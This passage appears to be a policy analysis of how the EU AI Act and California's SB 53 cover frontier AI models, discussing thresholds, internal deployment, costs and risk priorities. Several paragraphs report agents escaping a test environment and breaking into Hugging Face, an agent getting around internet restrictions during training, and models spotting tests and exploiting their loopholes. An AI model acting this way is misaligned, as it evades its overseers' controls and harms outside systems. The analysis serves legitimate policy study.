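The large company's model took about as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The EU's threshold covers the model, but the other two thresholds are ten times higher and exclude it. In late 2026, the higher thresholds spare the company compliance work on a model that is probably behind the leading ones, but they also remove the automatic check on whether the model is still dangerous. The company's revenue doesn't change the result in California, where revenue matters only once a developer has a frontier model.

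If the company had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California law would protect its safety staff when they reported dangers from the smaller model, because the whistleblower rules refer to foundation models in general. The law's publication duties concern only frontier models.

The start-up's model was trained with 20 times the computation set as the EU's threshold, so the EU expects the company to assess systemic risks as larger providers do. California requires it to publish the model's languages and intended uses, but not the results of any tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The case for sparing small companies is weaker here, because a company that can pay for such a large training run can probably pay for safety tests. A start-up can have a lot of money from investors and almost no sales, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold could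 include it where California's revenue threshold does not.

The third model is the most worrying because all three automatic triggers miss it. Only the EU can bring it into its stricter category without changing the rules, and officials would first have to notice the model and establish what it can do. California's SB 53 only encourages a frontier developer to report critical incidents involving its smaller models. The law doesn't apply at all to a developer that has never trained a frontier model, and legislators would have to amend the definition to cover one.

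## What is gained and lost by acting on these categories

Legislators in Europe, the United States and South Korea imposed duties on developers of advanced models while researchers were still working out how dangerous the models were and which safeguards worked. Legislating at that stage has drawbacks, as would the alternatives.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to study their effects on society. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer harm that rules could have prevented.

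Biological weapons show why waiting for firm evidence is risky. In 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. Firmer evidence could have come only from large, slow experiments with volunteers or from an attack.

Better testing may not settle the matter either, and a government that insists on conclusive test results may never get them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": a system's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests.

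Conclusions about AI also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, in which nobody has a clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop them, so the incident does not meet that definition, but it came much closer than a regulator relying on the earlier conclusion might have expected.

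Regulators also risk locking in a poor measure. The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission has not changed it despite repeated requests. But some measures do less damage than others if mistaken. A duty to report incidents takes some staff time and produces evidence that regulators can use to improve the rules. A ban on releasing models that fail an unreliable test could keep a useful product from millions of people and give regulators very little evidence.

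Bengio's first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Some frameworks require specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk emerges, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The AI Act combines parts of both, since a provider in the upper tier must assess its model's risks but doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch it.

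*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the evidence dilemma to state policy and noted that evaluators have limited techniques for finding out what a model can do. California enacted SB 53 three months later. The law relies mostly on disclosure and incident reports, which is sensible when tests are this weak. The case for acting early is strongest for such duties, provided that government staff have time to read what companies submit.

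### Harm before release

Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing its model on the EU market, but several incidents in 2026 happened during testing or training. The July attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found the three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run, which the company then stopped.

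Companies also use their models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If legal duties began only at release, a company could use its most capable model to write code and run experiments for months before any of those duties applied.

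There are good reasons for legal duties to begin at release. Regulators can check the release date, and developers run many experiments that never lead to a product. If the duties covered every experiment, a university team studying how to make models safer might have to prepare documentation for firms that will never build on its models.

The Act applies to some models before their release. Article 2(8) generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page that predates the July 2025 guidelines, explains that some duties concern the development of models intended for the market. A provider must notify the Commission about its training compute, record how it trained and tested the model, and assess systemic risks that stem from development.

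Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, and a provider in the upper tier must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it. The Canadian company would therefore have to start this work for its planned second model on the first day of that run, months before launch. Earlier small trial runs are not part of the lifecycle.

This interpretation depends heavily on what the company plans to do with the model. If the Canadian company plans to sell it in Europe, it has to consider the risks of development. The case for applying these duties is much weaker if the company plans to keep the model for its own research, though the model may be just as dangerous during testing.

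Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Hardwareluxx, relaying a Euronews article, reports that specialists doubt that it does because the incidents happened during testing. A Commission official, however, took the view that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

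Article 2(8) partly supports the official's argument, because its exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But a laboratory test that reaches real computers by accident doesn't clearly count as real-world testing, because nobody planned to test the model there. The Commission would also need to show an effect in Europe. Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission might point to European developers who rely on its platform.

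The same uncertainty affects incident reports. According to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be, in which case the Commission would depend on companies to report them voluntarily.

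### Models that a company keeps for itself

California's SB 53 expressly covers the risks of internal use, while the AI Act does not, and Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal use an open question. He finds the argument from recital 97 most persuasive. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. An internal coding assistant could therefore bring its underlying model under the rules, even if no customer used either.

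Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's questions and answers add a third condition, that the model must not have systemic risk. On that reading, the companies with the most capable models can't use the exception.

They might still rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He borrows the boundary between them from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process,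 even at full scale. In AI, training a model to deceive in order to study deception might count as scientific research. Making expensive chips run more efficiently during training would be closer to product research.

Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, and its purpose is entirely scientific. Purpose can be just as hard to judge, since a new learning method that begins as pure research may be used in a product the next year.

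The table applies Pistillo's reading to the Canadian company, assuming it has an office in Dublin and does not yet sell the model in Europe. The third row is an inference from the limits of his argument.

| What the company does | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Gives staff in Dublin a coding assistant built on the model | Arguably yes, because it has put a system into service in the EU |
| Runs the assistant in Toronto and sends the results to staff in Dublin | Arguably yes, at least to the system, because people use its output in the EU |
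| Runs the assistant in Toronto and uses the results only there | Probably not |
| Trains a small model in Dublin solely to study deception | Probably not, because this is scientific research |
| Has staff in Dublin use the model to improve its next commercial model | Arguably yes, because the research is aimed at a product |

The third row matters most because many leading developers are based in the United States. If an American company kept a model and its results there, the Commission would have little basis for applying the Act until the company planned to offer the model in Europe. This gap would remain even if the Court of Justice accepted all of Pistillo's argument.

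### One upper tier for very different models

Under Article 55, the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the provider of the most capable model of 2026. If the largest training runs have grown at the rate Epoch AI projected, they now use about 200 times the threshold. Companies make finer distinctions. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. The announcement gave OpenAI no additional duties under the AI Act.

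A defender of the single tier can reply that the same duty can require different amounts of work. Under the Commission's guidelines, measures to assess and reduce systemic risk should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate". A provider might need only a few weeks of tests for an ordinary model just above the threshold, but months of tests and strict security for one that can attack a power grid.

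The risk tiers in the Code of Practice make this easier, because signatories must link stronger safeguards to greater capabilities. But each company writes and can revise its own tiers, and the law sets no common level at which every developer must, for example, admit outside evaluators or wait for approval.

According to its questions and answers, the Commission might be able to adjust the existing compute threshold or add others. But its power under Article 51(3) concerns how models enter the upper tier, so an additional threshold would probably not impose stricter duties on models at the top of that tier. Legislators would have to amend the Act to do that.

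The lack of a higher step is most serious for AI that automates AI research. If models do much of the work of designing their successors, capabilities could increase faster than people can check them. Pistillo describes how three companies addressed this in the 2025 versions of their frameworks:

| Company | What it planned to look for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company; separately, one that can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities |
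| Google DeepMind | A model that makes AI progress much faster than in the past; separately, one that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost |
| OpenAI | A model's ability to accelerate AI research, including by improving itself |

These thresholds may not be far off. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

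The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must describe in their Model Reports how they have used a model to develop other models, and outline how they plan to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office should therefore learn about such work at signatories, if the model falls under the Act. But neither the Act nor the Code specifies what must happen when a model can replace a researcher.

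A threshold based on research work would fill this gap better than adding AGI to the law. A model could automate most AI research while failing a test of hearing or physical reasoning, so a duty that began with AGI might begin too late. Legislators could have added a research threshold, using the companies' own thresholds as a starting point. Someone would still have to decide what "fully automate" means, but a company could assess this partly from its records of which tasks its models had completed and how often staff had to step in.

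In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) describes Amodei's call for companies to slow down enough to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. She points out that much of what he wants is already law in the EU. Article 55 does require safety testing, security and incident reports, but it doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models. It also doesn't require a company to give outside evaluators desks, laptops and the freedom to publish, as Amodei proposes.

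### Costs and competition

Critics of the rules worry that compliance will cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. This is less of a concern for the largest models, because companies that can afford to develop them can usually afford a safety team. The Commission's questions and answers put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

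Suppose that training at the upper threshold costs €30 million and that the same price per operation applies at the lower one:

| | Upper tier, 10^25 FLOP | Lower tier, 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | €30 million | €300,000 |
| Compliance work in the first year | Ten employees, €1.5 million | One employee for four months, €50,000 |
| Compliance as a share of training cost | 5% | 17% |

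The staffing figures are invented, and outside evaluations or a delayed launch could raise the first percentage considerably. The example shows how a smaller compliance bill can be a heavier burden relative to a company's resources. To reduce this burden, recital 109 of the Act calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. A start-up in the upper tier may get lighter reporting requirements under the Code, but it still has to assess and reduce its model's risks.

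The rules can also save money for small firms that build on other companies' models. If a hundred such firms each spent €20,000 to find out what the same model could do, they would spend €2 million on work that its provider could largely do once. A European firm like the Danish recruitment company therefore has a reason to want large providers to document their models well, even if a European model developer would prefer fewer duties.

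Businesses and safety groups don't always take opposing public positions. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies in Europe, complaining that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence". The complaint has little bearing on what compliance should cost, but it suggests that at least one business group is worried about too little action as well as too much.

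SaferAI's proposal to focus on the few providers of the most capable models would also spare most small developers close scrutiny. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to influence the years that follow. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to impose penalties where appropriate. Penalties could provoke a political backlash. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

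Common rules can also help careful companies compete. A developer that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, and Bengio and colleagues identify this pressure to put speed first as an obstacle to managing risk. Amodei wants the American government to relax competition law so that developers can coordinate on safety. A law that binds every developer makes some of that coordination unnecessary. But the AI Act binds only companies that want to sell in Europe, and a company could respond by launching there later than elsewhere.

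Bengio and colleagues note that open models bring large research and commercial benefits, especially to people with fewer resources. But developers can't recall these models, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models without monitoring.

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models is narrower than it may sound. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires companies above a certain number of users to get a separate licence. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and users must pay or view advertisements. Suppose the Canadian company gave its 70-billion-parameter model away but charged businesses with more than a million users. Most small firms could use the model for free, but the company would have to prepare the same documents as a provider that charged everyone.

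This is a reasonable complaint for a developer that needs some income to keep releasing open models. The Commission could reply that a company with paying customers can spend some of its revenue on documentation, and that the exemption removes only some paperwork. The exemption doesn't apply in the upper tier, where an open developer has to do more of its safety work before release. That may discourage some valuable releases, but there is good reason to require it because a dangerous open model can't be recalled.

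### Extreme risks and everyday harms

The International AI Safety Report 2026 focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered, and is meant to complement other work, such as that of a scientific panel at the United Nations. Researchers can divide up the subject this way without losing much, but a regulator with a few dozen specialists may neglect one kind of harm by attending to another.

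People who emphasise everyday harms can point to better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common it is. Biased recruitment tools already harm the applicants they reject, while a pandemic caused with the help of AI remains a possibility. If regulators wait until frontier dangers are under control before turning to everyday harms, they might never give these victims priority.

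Those who emphasise extreme risks reply that some disasters can't be undone. Touzet wants enforcement to start with areas such as cyber risk, but she warns against ignoring biological weapons and loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". The developer is also best placed to prevent many of these disasters, because it can test a model before anyone else has access. Discrimination, by contrast, often depends on how an employer or landlord uses the model, and anti-discrimination laws already apply to many of those decisions.

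Much of the disagreement comes from probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose a safeguard prevents a disaster that would kill a million people. If the disaster would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the safeguard saves an average of 1,000 lives a year. If the chance is one in a million, it saves an average of one. Both camps could accept this calculation and still choose different priorities. They may also disagree about how to compare a small chance of many deaths with certain but less severe harm to many people.

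The term "systemic risk" adds to the confusion because Bengio and colleagues, as they acknowledge, use it differently from the AI Act. They mean the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. They found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They also report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. Neither effect is among the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess.

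The EU's timetable currently favours the prevention of extreme risks. The Digital Omnibus left the systemic-risk rules unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment to December 2027. For 16 months, the Commission can fine the provider of a leading model for failing to assess cyber risks, while the Danish firm's recruitment tool doesn't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The delay has practical reasons, but applicants whom the tool treats unfairly in the meantime lack the protection of those requirements.

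Enforcement has been less one-sided. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's first requests for information concerned copyright and training data as well as safety. New transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content also took effect in August 2026. Soares quotes Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, who doubts that labels will be enough because chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to a machine. If she is right, the Act's duties on everyday harms need to be more effective, and cutting back the tests for biological weapons would not make them so.
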